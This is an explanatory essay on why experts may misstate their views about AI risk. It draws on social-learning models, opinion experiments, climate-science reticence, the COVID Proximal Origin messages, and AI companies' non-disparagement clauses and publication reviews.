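Everyone in this model knows the size of the reward and discounts correctly for it, but a false consensus can still form because discounting what people said cannot recover evidence they never acted on. The reward raises the overall chance of a false consensus only from 25 to 28 percent, since a false consensus against the rewarded answer becomes rarer. A reader who knows which answer is rewarded should therefore put more trust in a consensus that goes against it.

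These figures hold if there are no delayed cascades, meaning that once learning has begun, no single endorsement can push the group into a cascade. Delayed cascades cannot occur if strong private evidence is rarer than weak evidence. Without that condition, a larger reward can improve the record.

In an example from Gradwohl and colleagues, each person has a test that points to one of two accounts. The test is 90 percent accurate with probability 5/7 and 75 percent accurate otherwise. At *v* = 3/7, the threshold for endorsing the rival is 71 percent, so even the less accurate test is enough to make someone endorse it. If the first person endorses the favoured account, their test must therefore have supported it, and a cascade starts immediately.

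At *v* = 7/13, the threshold rises to 77 percent, and the person with the 75 percent test endorses the favoured account too. Because listeners know this, one endorsement no longer settles the question, and the next people keep using their own tests. The chance of a false consensus on the favoured account falls from 16.3 to 15.6 percent, and the reliability of a consensus on it rises from 85.7 to 86.3 percent. The improvement is small, and a large enough reward reverses it, as at *v* = 3/4, where a false consensus is more likely than at *v* = 3/7.

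People in the model can only endorse an account, whereas AI researchers also publish experiments and arguments, which would help readers because they can check these without trusting the author. But the model also gives everyone the same reward and lets everyone know its size, while AI experts work under different pressures that outsiders can only guess at, which would make it harder for readers to correct for what experts hold back.

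### Do audiences discount enough?

Braghieri ran experiments with students at the University of California's Santa Barbara and San Diego campuses to see how much information real audiences lose. In three waves between 2019 and 2023, 1,699 students rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 0 to 10. Some topics, such as reparations for slavery and removing Confederate statues, were sensitive on campus, while others, such as school uniforms and abolishing the penny, were not.

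Braghieri promised some of the students complete anonymity and told the rest that about 200 fellow students would see their individual answers. In San Diego, the second group also saw their own first and last names on the screen.

Answers on sensitive topics moved slightly towards the view that students considered more acceptable on campus. An index of these topics shifted by about 0.13 standard deviations. On individual statements, the shift ranged from 0.11 points for deporting illegal immigrants to 0.33 points for whether racial microaggressions were an important problem. There was no comparable shift on the neutral topics.

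The loss of information was much larger. Public statements were 30 to 50 percent less informative than private ones, according to Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, an article from Bocconi University, where Braghieri works. Braghieri measured this by how well the answers predicted other facts about the students. One test was how well a student's view on transgender athletes predicted whether they would give money to a charity that campaigns for those athletes. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect prediction, private answers scored 0.83 and public ones 0.73.

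A reader who looked only at the averages would therefore conclude that little was wrong. A small average shift can do so much damage because independents and Republicans changed their answers more than Democrats did, which made students with different politics look more alike. An earlier draft, Braghieri (2021), reports that in the first wave the gap between liberals and everyone else was one and a half times as large in private as in public.

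Those losses affect even an expert reader who knows exactly how students distort their answers. To test ordinary readers, Braghieri paid 656 other students for accurate guesses about what their peers had said. When nothing drew their attention to social image, they tended to take public statements as authentic. When Braghieri asked them outright to infer the private answers from the public ones, they overcorrected, guessing that their peers distorted their answers more than they really did. Students in an earlier version of the experiment did not systematically overcorrect, probably because they first saw two examples of how public answers compared with private ones.

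Even those students misjudged who was distorting their answers. Most did not identify political ideology as the main difference, and many guessed that white and male students distorted more than others. An accurate estimate of the average distortion is of limited use to someone deciding whether to believe a particular speaker.

Brownback, Burke and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023), in *Inference from Biased Polls*, found a similar weakness among people at the University of Arkansas. They compared what one group said it would do with what another group did when real money was at stake. For example, 75 percent said they would donate a dollar to a children's hospital, but only 62 percent of those with a real choice did. They then paid 271 people to predict the real choices after seeing a sample of either claims or choices.

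The predictors sensibly gave less weight to claims than to choices. But they did not give extra weight to unflattering claims, such as admitting that one would keep the money, and they discounted the most inflated claims no more than the rest. They could have known which claims to discount most, because when a separate group of 39 people from the same university rated how virtuous each action seemed, those ratings predicted where claims would be most inflated. A reader who judged the ten experts in the same way would discount their silence by the same amount whether the pressure to keep quiet was mild or severe.

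Readers can also be too suspicious. Angeli and Lowe (2022), in *Virtue Signals*, sent emails from fictitious students to 11,450 American academics, asking to meet about graduate study. Academics who had never tweeted in support of racial justice were 5.3 percentage points less likely to agree to meet a student with a distinctively Black name than one with a distinctively white name. Those who had tweeted in support were 1.9 points more likely to do so. The tweets were therefore informative, but roughly half of the 1,752 graduate students in a follow-up survey thought they were almost uninformative.

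The tweets were much less informative when academics were under the most pressure to speak out. Tweets from the weeks after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020 predicted almost nothing about how the academics who posted them treated Black students, while tweets from several months later predicted a good deal. A reader who discounted all public statements by the same amount would therefore be wrong about at least one of these periods.

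All three studies took place in the United States, mostly at universities, and concerned moral or political attitudes rather than technical judgments. Students know a lot about what their classmates find embarrassing, while someone reading about AI from outside the field may not know which opinions are embarrassing to hold in a given laboratory or institute. There is therefore little reason to expect outside readers to correct for experts who hold back any better than the students corrected for their classmates.

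### Who the experts' neighbours are

A reader might also ask whom the experts talk to. In *Truth and Conformity on Networks*, Mohseni and Williams modelled people who want both to state the truth and to agree with their peers. These people learn from private evidence and from one another's public statements, and they revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. In the model, people communicated more honestly and acquired true beliefs more reliably in social networks that maintained diverse opinions.

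A plausible reason is that someone whose colleagues already disagree will annoy some of them whatever they say, and so loses less by being honest. If this holds for AI, statements from ten experts at organisations with open disagreements are better evidence than statements from ten experts at an organisation where everyone says the same thing, even if both groups are equally competent. This would be true whether that organisation is a company where nobody voices worry or a safety institute where everyone does.

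Pressure to conform can also affect what researchers do. *Conformity in scientific networks* (2020) models scientists who choose between actions without knowing which gives the better result, and who prefer, other things being equal, to do what their neighbours in the network do. Conformity generally makes an accurate consensus harder to reach, though the outcome depends on the shape of the network and can be a lasting split in both belief and action. If AI researchers avoid certain experiments because their colleagues do, readers cannot correct for this by discounting what experts say, because the results of those experiments don't exist.

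### How novices choose between experts

Most readers can't estimate a suppression rate and have to decide whom to believe. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers how a novice can choose between experts who disagree when the novice doesn't know enough to judge their reasons directly. The novice can still look at how the experts argue, how many others agree with them, what credentials they have, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

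Counting how many experts hold a view is the easiest of these and the most distorted when experts keep quiet. *Testimonial Norms* analyses the reliability of simple rules, such as believing whatever most experts appear to endorse. If the risk is high and all ten experts are candid, a majority voices worry 63 percent of the time. If half of the worried experts keep quiet, that falls to 5 percent. With a hundred experts and the same rate of silence, a majority would almost never voice worry.

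Goldman had a separate objection to relying on the number of experts who agree. If a guru's thousand followers repeat whatever the guru says, their agreement adds no evidence, since they would have agreed whether or not the guru was right. Further experts add weight only to the extent that they would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false. This is the independence assumption again, and a novice can sometimes check it by finding out whether an expert did their own research or learned the view from a colleague.

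When experts debate in the open, a novice who can't follow the technical details may still be able to judge them by how they argue, for example by noticing that one answers every objection and the other keeps changing the subject. But this works only for objections that somebody raises. If experts with doubts keep quiet, the side they would have opposed will look better than it should. Relying on credentials has a similar problem, because the people who award them may share the prevailing view.

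A novice can use an expert's interests to judge which way the expert might lean. An AI company's employee has a financial reason to play down danger, and a campaigner whose donors fear catastrophe has a reason to play it up. A statement against the speaker's interest therefore deserves extra weight, as long as the novice has identified the interest correctly. For example, an employee who warns about AI may seem brave to outsiders but be saying what colleagues want to hear. An expert's stake in the answer also doesn't show that their statement is false.

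Goldman thought that past success could give a novice good grounds for trusting an expert, because people who cannot make a prediction can often check it later. Someone who knows no astronomy can still see whether a predicted eclipse happens. Novices can likewise check an AI expert's forecasts of what systems will be able to do next year, and pressure to conform affects the expert's score only if it changed the forecast. But nobody has a track record on AI catastrophe, and an expert who is good at predicting what systems can do may be no better than others at predicting whether people will keep control of them.

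## Where else have experts misstated a risk, and how did it come to light?

Outsiders can seldom compare what experts say about a danger with what those experts privately believe, or with what happens later. Two disputes partly allow such comparisons. Scientists have checked some early climate projections against thirty years of measurements, and American politicians have published private messages in which virologists discussed where COVID-19 came from.

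### Scientific reticence about rising seas

The climate scientist James Hansen told a court that sea level would probably rise by more than a metre this century if greenhouse gas emissions kept growing. A lawyer for car manufacturers challenged him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, Hansen (2007) recalls that he could not, even though conversations and emails with the relevant scientists suggested that they were deeply concerned about the ice sheets.

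Hansen blamed "scientific reticence", a caution that scientists learn in training and that helps their careers. In 1978, John Mercer warned that global warming could break up the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several metres. Scientists who called the paper alarmist seemed more authoritative, and Hansen thought that those who played down the danger also got more research money. The US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund Hansen's work after a 1981 paper on the effects of burning fossil fuels.

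Hansen's best evidence about private views comes from a conference in Amherst in the late 1980s, after Hansen had told Congress that human activity was already warming the planet. Participants told the journalist Richard Kerr that in a secret ballot most of them would say the warming had probably begun. They were bothered that Hansen was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". Kuran also used a secret ballot to define falsification, but nobody at Amherst held one, so the participants were only guessing about their colleagues. Kerr's article reported the gap between private and public views, but a friend from Hansen's home town read it and thought Hansen had been wrong.

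In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres this century. The projection left out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because the IPCC could not estimate them. The climate scientist James Hansen thought this badly misleading. He calculated that if the ice sheets added 1 centimetre between 2005 and 2015 and the amount doubled every decade, the sea would rise by about 5 metres this century. Richard Alley, one of the IPCC's lead authors, said that "we don't know enough to give an answer".

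The IPCC stated the omission openly, so it is hard to call this falsification. But many journalists reported that the IPCC had reduced its forecast, so the report's caveat did not stop readers from being misled. Hansen also conceded that he could not prove that reticence existed.

### Erring on the side of least drama

*Climate change prediction* (2013), by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, collected studies that compared the IPCC's projections with later measurements. The 2001 report projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank faster than any of the models in the 2007 assessment had simulated. Temperature rose roughly as projected. The IPCC's first report, from 1990, overestimated the rise in both temperature and sea level.

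A projection can be too low because a model lacks some process, even if nobody is hiding a belief, so Brysse and colleagues also interviewed scientists between 2008 and 2011. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, said that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than the figures in the IPCC's report. Neil Harris, who contributed to two of the reports, said that each had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities, partly because scientists had seen the fossil fuel industry vilify a lead author of the 1995 report. These remarks come closest to describing knowledge falsification, but they are two people's impressions of their colleagues, and nobody recorded the colleagues' private estimates at the time.

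Scientists may have feared the kind of criticism NASA had received in 1992. In February of that year, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. Conservative newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said the agency would issue no further press release until "we have a complete story to tell". A severe Arctic ozone hole formed in 2011.

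Brysse and colleagues nonetheless attribute most of the bias to scientists' own values, particularly restraint, which leads them to demand stronger evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a dull one. Geologists in the 1980s resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, although no industry or government had a stake in the answer. A scientist who sincerely applies this double standard ends up with a lower private estimate too, and so isn't hiding a higher one from the public.

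In *The best case for worst case scenarios*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019) called the evidence for scientific reticence "weak tea". Schmidt thought the examples showed that scientists prefer things they can calculate, and pointed to researchers who had made dramatic forecasts, such as the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice. Schmidt also noted that the theory is hard to refute, since reticent scientists will not admit to reticence. Stefan Rahmstorf, another climate scientist, replied in the comments that such forecasts were exceptions. Scientists who make them risk ridicule, and a committee that writes by consensus tends to settle on what most members can accept.

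### Seepage from public debate

*Seepage* (Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues, 2015) argued that people who deny climate change can influence even the scientists who rebut them. Scientists may play down a threat to avoid being called "alarmist", or wrongly assume that most colleagues disagree with them. They may also underestimate how much repeated arguments affect their own thinking.

The test case was a period of about 15 years when the planet warmed more slowly than before. According to a summary on the blog Shaping Tomorrow's World, scientists wrote many papers about this "pause" but had made no similar effort to explain an earlier period of unusually fast warming. In a post quoted by the blog HotWhopper (2015), the climate scientist Richard Betts objected that researchers had studied short-term variability in the 1990s too. Lewandowsky answered in *Voices from the climate community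 on "seepage"* that Betts had picked the wrong years for comparison, and that papers on the slowdown treated an ordinary fluctuation as a puzzle.

Neither side had evidence of what scientists privately believed, but Lewandowsky had a kind of first-hand admission that Hansen lacked. Andrew Dessler, a scientist, told him that facing public attacks probably "causes me to water down what I say". Lewandowsky and colleagues described the influence as inadvertent, which makes it closer to self-deception than to falsification, and they accepted that the research on the slowdown was sound.

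### Do climate assessments still run low?

Two researchers at Tulane University compared the IPCC's 1996 projection with thirty years of satellite data. The IPCC had expected sea level to rise by almost 8 centimetres, and it rose by 9, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. The projected contribution from melting ice sheets was more than 2 centimetres too low, so the projections for other contributions must have been too high. Hansen was right that the IPCC had underestimated the ice melt, but its projection of the total rise was close.

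Other tests of climate projections have found both overestimates and underestimates. *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* (Camargo) found that the two agreed well over 96 percent of the ocean, though the projections tended to overestimate the contribution from water added to the sea. In *The world is on track to warm 25% more*, Aris (2026) reports a study which found that the climate models scientists had set aside for predicting too much warming were the accurate ones. On that basis, existing policies would lead to 3.25°C of warming instead of 2.6°C.

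*Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, 2026) examines wording rather than outcomes. It uses language models to compare about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from the IPCC's technical summaries, its summaries for policymakers and newspapers. At both steps, the claims moved towards the severe end of the range in the source. The policy scholar Roger Pielke calls the results preliminary in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, but thinks they refute Hansen and Brysse.

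A summary can be more dramatic than the technical text while both understate what will happen. The shift between technical text and policy summary was largest in 2007, in the same assessment that Hansen considered far too cautious about ice. Still, the results do show that a bias among specialists can be lost before their findings reach a newspaper. Pielke also complains that researchers rely too heavily on scenarios with implausibly high emissions. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* points out that scientists use these scenarios to explore possible futures, not to predict them, but Pielke doubts that most readers know the difference.

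Honest caution explains most of the climate record better than insincerity does. The Amherst conference and the interviews suggest there was also some falsification, but nobody has measured how much. None of this work shows how many members of the public came to believe something different as a result.

### The Proximal Origin paper

In early 2020, scientists considered two main explanations for COVID-19. The virus could have passed from animals to people naturally, or it could have escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the outbreak began. "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2", which *Nature Medicine* published on 17 March 2020, rejected the laboratory explanation. Kristian Andersen, Eddie Holmes, Robert Garry and Andrew Rambaut were among its authors.

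According to The Intercept (2023), the paper played a leading role in creating the impression of a scientific consensus that the virus had emerged naturally. In *We Just Need to Re-Convince Ourselves It's Coincidence*, Pielke writes that Anthony Fauci and Francis Collins, who then ran two of the main US health research agencies, promoted the paper without disclosing that they had helped initiate it.

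The authors had discussed the question on Slack, a workplace messaging service. In June 2023, the House of Representatives' Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic subpoenaed Andersen's messages, and House members accidentally released some of them the next month. Senator Rand Paul's office published more on 21 July 2026. The gap therefore took between three and six years to come to light. Many of those who have since quoted the messages are critics of the paper, including Pielke and the news site Public (in *Top Scientists Misled Congress About Covid Origins*), so they may have picked the most damaging lines.

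| Date | Where | Statement | Quoted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2020 | Private | Andersen calls a laboratory escape "so friggin' likely to have happened" | Public |
| 17 March 2020 | Public | "we do not believe that any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible" | Pielke |
| 16 April 2020 | Private | Andersen is "still not fully convinced that no culture was involved" | Public |
| 11 June 2020 | Private | Andersen has "less confidence in that statement at this stage" | Pielke |
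| 21 September 2021 | Private | Rambaut: "We just need to re-convince ourselves it is coincidence" | Pielke |
| 11 July 2023 | Public | Andersen testifies that by publication a "culturing" scenario no longer seemed plausible | Pielke |

"Culture" here means growing a virus in laboratory cells, where it can acquire new features. The "coincidence" was that the virus had appeared in Wuhan with a furin cleavage site, which helps it enter human cells. A leaked 2018 grant proposal involving the Wuhan Institute of Virology had described inserting such sites into bat coronaviruses.

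In the June exchange, Andersen put the chance of a laboratory origin at 30 percent and Holmes at 20 percent, which he later revised to 10. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, in *Slack Messages Reveal Proximal Origin Authors Privately Doubted the Science*, contrasts these figures with the certainty expressed in the paper.

The authors say in their defence that they changed their minds when new evidence came in. U.S. Right to Know, which campaigns on the issue, reports in its *Visual timeline* that they attributed the change mainly to the discovery of a similar virus in pangolins (scaly anteaters). It adds that they saw within minutes that the pangolin virus was too different to be a direct ancestor. But that virus could still have mattered, because a feature found in a wild animal's virus can be explained without a laboratory.

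Some of the messages support this defence. On 6 May 2020, Andersen privately told his co-authors that their conclusions were "solid" and stuck to the science. In June he reported "less confidence", which implies he had been more confident earlier, so the June odds don't show what anyone believed in March. All the odds also favoured a natural origin, as the paper did.

The message of 16 April is harder to explain, because the word "still" suggests the doubt had never gone away. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 testimony. Some messages suggest social pressure too. The Daily Wire reported that on 2 February Rambaut warned of the uproar that would follow if anyone serious accused China of even an accidental release. In May, Holmes wrote that the group had been among the first to raise the possibility of a laboratory escape, "although I obviously can't say that".

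The authors probably came to favour a natural origin sincerely but claimed more certainty than they felt. Few people would call a possibility implausible if they gave it a 30 percent chance. The case for falsification is stronger for the period after publication, when they discussed their doubts in private and kept defending the paper.

It is also hard to show how the paper affected what people later believed. *Reconciling differences pertaining to the origin of SARS-CoV-2*, a later journal article, repeats its statement that the virus "is not a laboratory construct", but only when setting out one of the competing theories. Casadevall, Weiss and Imperiale (2021), in *Can Science Help Resolve the Controversy*, favoured an animal source but stressed that science could offer only probabilities. *Virology under the Microscope* judged that a natural origin had the strongest evidence, and cited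 later research as well. The origin is still in dispute, and Carlson (2026) reports in *Animal spillover?* that the release of Fauci's pandemic diaries revived the argument that year. The paper may have been right about the virus, in which case it misled readers only about how sure its authors were.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

In AI, as in both cases, outsiders rely on specialists who can expect criticism if they sound alarmed and who can discuss their doubts in private.

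The largest difference is that climate scientists can check their projections against measured outcomes, which forecasters of an AI catastrophe lack. NASA's ozone warning was for a particular spring, and it proved wrong within months. Warnings that AI could one day escape human control usually have no such date, and neither do reassurances that it won't. The origin of COVID-19 is a past event, and finding a wild virus or a laboratory record might still settle how it began.

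Private evidence about AI may also be harder to obtain. Rambaut suggested that the virologists "stay off email" because public-records requests could expose their correspondence. Public-records laws generally don't cover the staff of private AI companies. A legislature could subpoena their messages, but outsiders otherwise depend on leaks, lawsuits and researchers who choose to disclose what they think.

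Readers also can't infer from these cases whether experts are overstating or understating AI risk. Hansen and the virologists' critics both describe experts who understated a danger, but climate scientists have made overestimates too, and newspapers made the IPCC's claims sound more severe. An AI researcher's technical paper could likewise understate a risk while news coverage of the paper overstates it.

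## What pressures lead AI experts to misstate their views, and in which direction?

Contracts and internal messages show that some AI companies have tried to limit what their staff say in public. For most other pressures, including nearly all pressures to exaggerate, the evidence is an argument from motive, that experts may say something because they would gain by saying it. Such arguments can be right, but they don't distinguish an expert who misstates their views from one who sincerely holds convenient views.

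### Contracts that forbid criticism

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to passages quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. That equity was likely worth millions of dollars, according to another passage, reposted by the programmer Simon Willison.

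In two cases Vox reviewed, departing employees had seven days to decide whether to sign, which left little time to find a lawyer. Most departing employees gave in, but when one declined to sign and sought legal advice, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead said it could prevent him from selling it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, saying that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. But Altman and other senior executives had signed documents containing such terms, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. The dispute resurfaced when twelve former employees tried to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). One of them, Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, a rival, said that Altman had lied to staff about the agreements. The judge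 refused the brief because it made factual claims and did not help with the legal questions.

The threat could have worked even if OpenAI never carried it out, since there is nobody to punish if everyone obeys. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a former employee has $2 million in equity and sees a 5 percent chance of losing it over a critical blog post. The expected cost of publishing is then $100,000, which could be enough to deter them.

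Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement in 2024, although he expected this to cost his family most of its wealth. Someone willing to give up that much probably has unusually strong views, so the former employees who spoke out were likely more alarmed than those who didn't. Loury describes a similar effect, in which moderates stay silent and leave a debate to the zealots.

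On 23 May 2024, OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its exit paperwork and said it would release former staff from it unless the company had made the same promise to them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Few people announced that they were free to speak, so some observers doubted that OpenAI had released them. About half a dozen former employees later told Piper that it had. One of those released pointed out that most people don't want to disparage a former employer anyway, or to attach their name to a controversy.

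Outsiders sometimes made the clause sound harsher than it was. In a letter to Altman, the American legislators Warren and Trahan wrote that departing employees who criticised OpenAI "would lose all vested equity". Piper had written only that they could lose it, and Altman said nobody had lost theirs.

The non-disparagement clause mattered most for people whose later work involved judging AI companies. At least 12 former OpenAI employees were working on AI policy at the time and 6 on safety evaluations, though it isn't clear how many had signed. Someone in such a job may also avoid criticising any particular company to look impartial, so a reader can't tell whether their silence comes from that or from fear of losing money.

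A clause of this kind usually pushes former employees towards understating the risk, since the most newsworthy thing they could say is that the company is reckless. But it doesn't forbid them from saying that AI in general might kill everyone. It also silences those who think the company exaggerates the danger of its models to impress people, because that is criticism too.

Anthropic also used such clauses. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that they had been standard in its severance agreements and appeared in some employment contracts outside the United States, but that Anthropic never tied them to vested equity. The company began removing them in June 2024 and said that anyone who had signed one could say so. McCandlish regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about this. A critic who had seen some of them replied that they had plainly forbidden signatories to mention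 the clause. McCandlish then said he wasn't denying that Anthropic had offered confidential agreements, and that it would still honour mutual ones.

### The protest at Google DeepMind

On 3 November 2026, The Washington Post reported that staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, were protesting against a clause that bans them from criticising the company even after they leave. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reports that dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause and that some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. One employee argued that the public deserves to know about potential harms and often has no other way to find out.

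Google replied that it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility" and did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Google has dropped the restriction from new contracts but has not changed the old ones. An anonymous employee said that if Google couldn't enforce the clause, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". Another explanation is that company lawyers often copy old terms into new contracts without much thought. Either way, an employee who wants to speak out has to trust that Google won't later decide to enforce the clause.

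The protest began after two DeepMind researchers resigned over military work in October, which led British colleagues to check their own contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). The research engineer Sofia Liguori left over Google's contracts with Israel and the Pentagon, and Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, explicitly contrasts her reasons with fears of an AI apocalypse.

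Liguori told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she had been prepared for Google to fire her, but that "being sued by Google is different". She spoke publicly before a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. She also said that, while she still worked there, a senior manager refused her request to discuss the Israeli contract in a team meeting, and that news links she had posted disappeared if they contained the word "genocide", because of a rule against "aggressive language".

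Her case shows that a clause can frighten even someone ready to lose her job, but not that anyone at DeepMind is hiding a high estimate of catastrophic AI risk. The staff who told the Post about potential harms come closer to showing this, although they didn't say what they would disclose if they could.

### What companies let researchers publish

Employers can also change the papers themselves. In 2020, Google began requiring scientists to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before studying "sensitive topics" such as facial analysis. In at least three cases, the company asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light, according to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020). A reprint of the story, Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), quotes a senior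 manager who was reviewing a study of content recommendation technology. The manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this didn't mean hiding from "the real challenges".

With that addition, the instruction sounds milder than it does in the headline, but a scientist who receives it shortly before publication will probably still soften something. Google's list of sensitive topics also included China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services. The reported topics did not include loss of control over AI, which few at Google were working on in 2020.

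Refusing a company's request to withhold research could put a researcher's job at risk. In December 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost her job after the company asked her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. She has since become a prominent critic of talk about human extinction from AI, so companies that suppress bad news can also suppress the work of experts who don't fear catastrophe.

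OpenAI had a similar dispute over research on jobs. WIRED reported in December 2025 that the company had become more reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left partly for this reason. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied internally that the company should discuss hard subjects, but that as a leading AI developer it also had to build solutions. OpenAI disputed that it was suppressing research.

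Loury's worry about biased evidence applies to this kind of review, except that an employer, rather than a scholarly community, selects the evidence. If a company only softens a paper's conclusions, readers may still be able to check them against the data.

### Shares and loyalty

Experts can also feel pressure to protect a company when no contract requires it. An employee who owns shares in an AI company loses money if a warning lowers the share price. If the company is publicly traded, the loss shows within hours. In February 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after its chatbot Bard made a mistake about a telescope in an advertisement. An employee who remembers that might hesitate to tell a reporter that a new model worries them.

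This is only an inference, and owning shares can also encourage employees to warn about risks. If investors take a frightening model as a sign of technical leadership, a warning could make the employee richer. Listed companies must tell investors about important risks, and their lawyers tend to list every danger they can to avoid lawsuits. A company's annual report may therefore be more alarming than its press releases.

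Loyalty is easier to document in at least one case. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He also said that Google had acted very responsibly. While he worked there, he had taken his employer's interests into account without needing to be threatened, as most considerate employees do.

### Fear of seeming unserious

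In politics, the main risk of speaking candidly is losing credibility. Someone who interviewed people working on AI policy in Washington while evaluating a grant got the impression that many feared an AI takeover most but talked more about terrorists using AI to design biological weapons, because they considered that argument easier to defend. They also thought the danger from such weapons was real, so their case resembles that of the witness who talks about hiring software when asked about the gravest dangers of AI. The interviewer admitted guessing at their private views, and other people accused of hiding their fears in this way have denied it.

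Almost all of these policy workers feared that a clumsy newcomer would discredit an idea for everyone else, which they called "poisoning the well". Suppose some amateurs propose to congressional staff that developers of powerful AI should need a licence. The amateurs don't know which politicians might support the idea, and they talk at length about superintelligence. The staff are polite, but laugh about the meeting afterwards. When an established organisation proposes much the same licence six months later, the staff already associate it with cranks.

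The people who apply this pressure often hold the belief they want others to keep quiet about. More experienced people who fear an AI takeover tell newcomers with the same fear that voicing it will harm the cause. This makes it harder to speak openly, because anyone who does risks other people's reputations as well as their own.

There is little evidence about how large the penalty is. The interviewer had heard one second-hand story of an advocate in Washington who lost standing after admitting to serious concern about superintelligence. The fear is plausible, because congressional staff are busy and judge proposals partly by who supports them. But the advocates may overestimate the risk of speaking openly, and by all staying inside the Overton window they help keep it where it is. One interviewee disagreed with their approach and wanted a new organisation not to coordinate its message with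 theirs. Such restraint could mislead people even if it is justified.

Academics have also had reasons to avoid looking foolish. In 2015, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A doctoral student who heard a leading scientist say this had a reason to keep fears of catastrophe out of a job application. That pressure has probably weakened since Hinton and Bengio began warning about AI, and in some departments a student may now find it harder to say the danger is overblown.

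Nobody has shown how many academics hid their views. Many left catastrophe out of their papers because they had no experiment to run on it, which is a sound reason to study something else.

### Reasons to exaggerate

Critics of AI alarm think that these pressures are small compared with the rewards for frightening people. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who predict doom and people who promise abundance share an inflated picture of AI, in which systems that produce plausible text are forerunners of an all-powerful mind. On this view, a company that warns about its product is also advertising it, and the warnings distract from the harm AI is already doing to workers, artists and people whom automated systems misjudge.

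The critics' favourite example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the full version because it feared people would misuse it, for example to produce fake news. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning scientist then at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping the model and spreading fear. That November, OpenAI released the full version, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

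The attention the announcement attracted doesn't show that OpenAI was insincere. The company said at the time that it wasn't sure withholding the model was the right decision, and people can honestly fear something that doesn't happen. Calling a model dangerous is also an odd way to sell it to most customers. A bank that wants software to answer customers' letters, for example, would rather hear that it is reliable.

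A second charge is that large companies talk about extinction to obtain rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Ng made this charge in an interview with the Australian Financial Review in October 2023, saying that big technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for this purpose. Their best evidence was that Altman had publicly asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license the most powerful models.

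Ng and LeCun had interests too, since Ng invests in AI start-ups and LeCun's employer, Meta, was giving its models away. OpenAI's other lobbying also does not fit the charge neatly. TIME reported in 2023 that the company had pressed the European Union to weaken its AI law, and in 2024 OpenAI opposed a Californian safety bill that applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. A critic can reply that a company may want rules it helps to write while resisting rules written by others, which is possible, but the theory then fits almost anything the company does.

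In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, made the same accusation against Anthropic, saying that the company was using fear to shape regulation in its own favour. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Anthropic had supported a Californian law that exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Its support for that law counts against the idea that Anthropic wanted to crush start-ups, but the company could still benefit if fear of AI led governments to restrict the open models that compete with its own.

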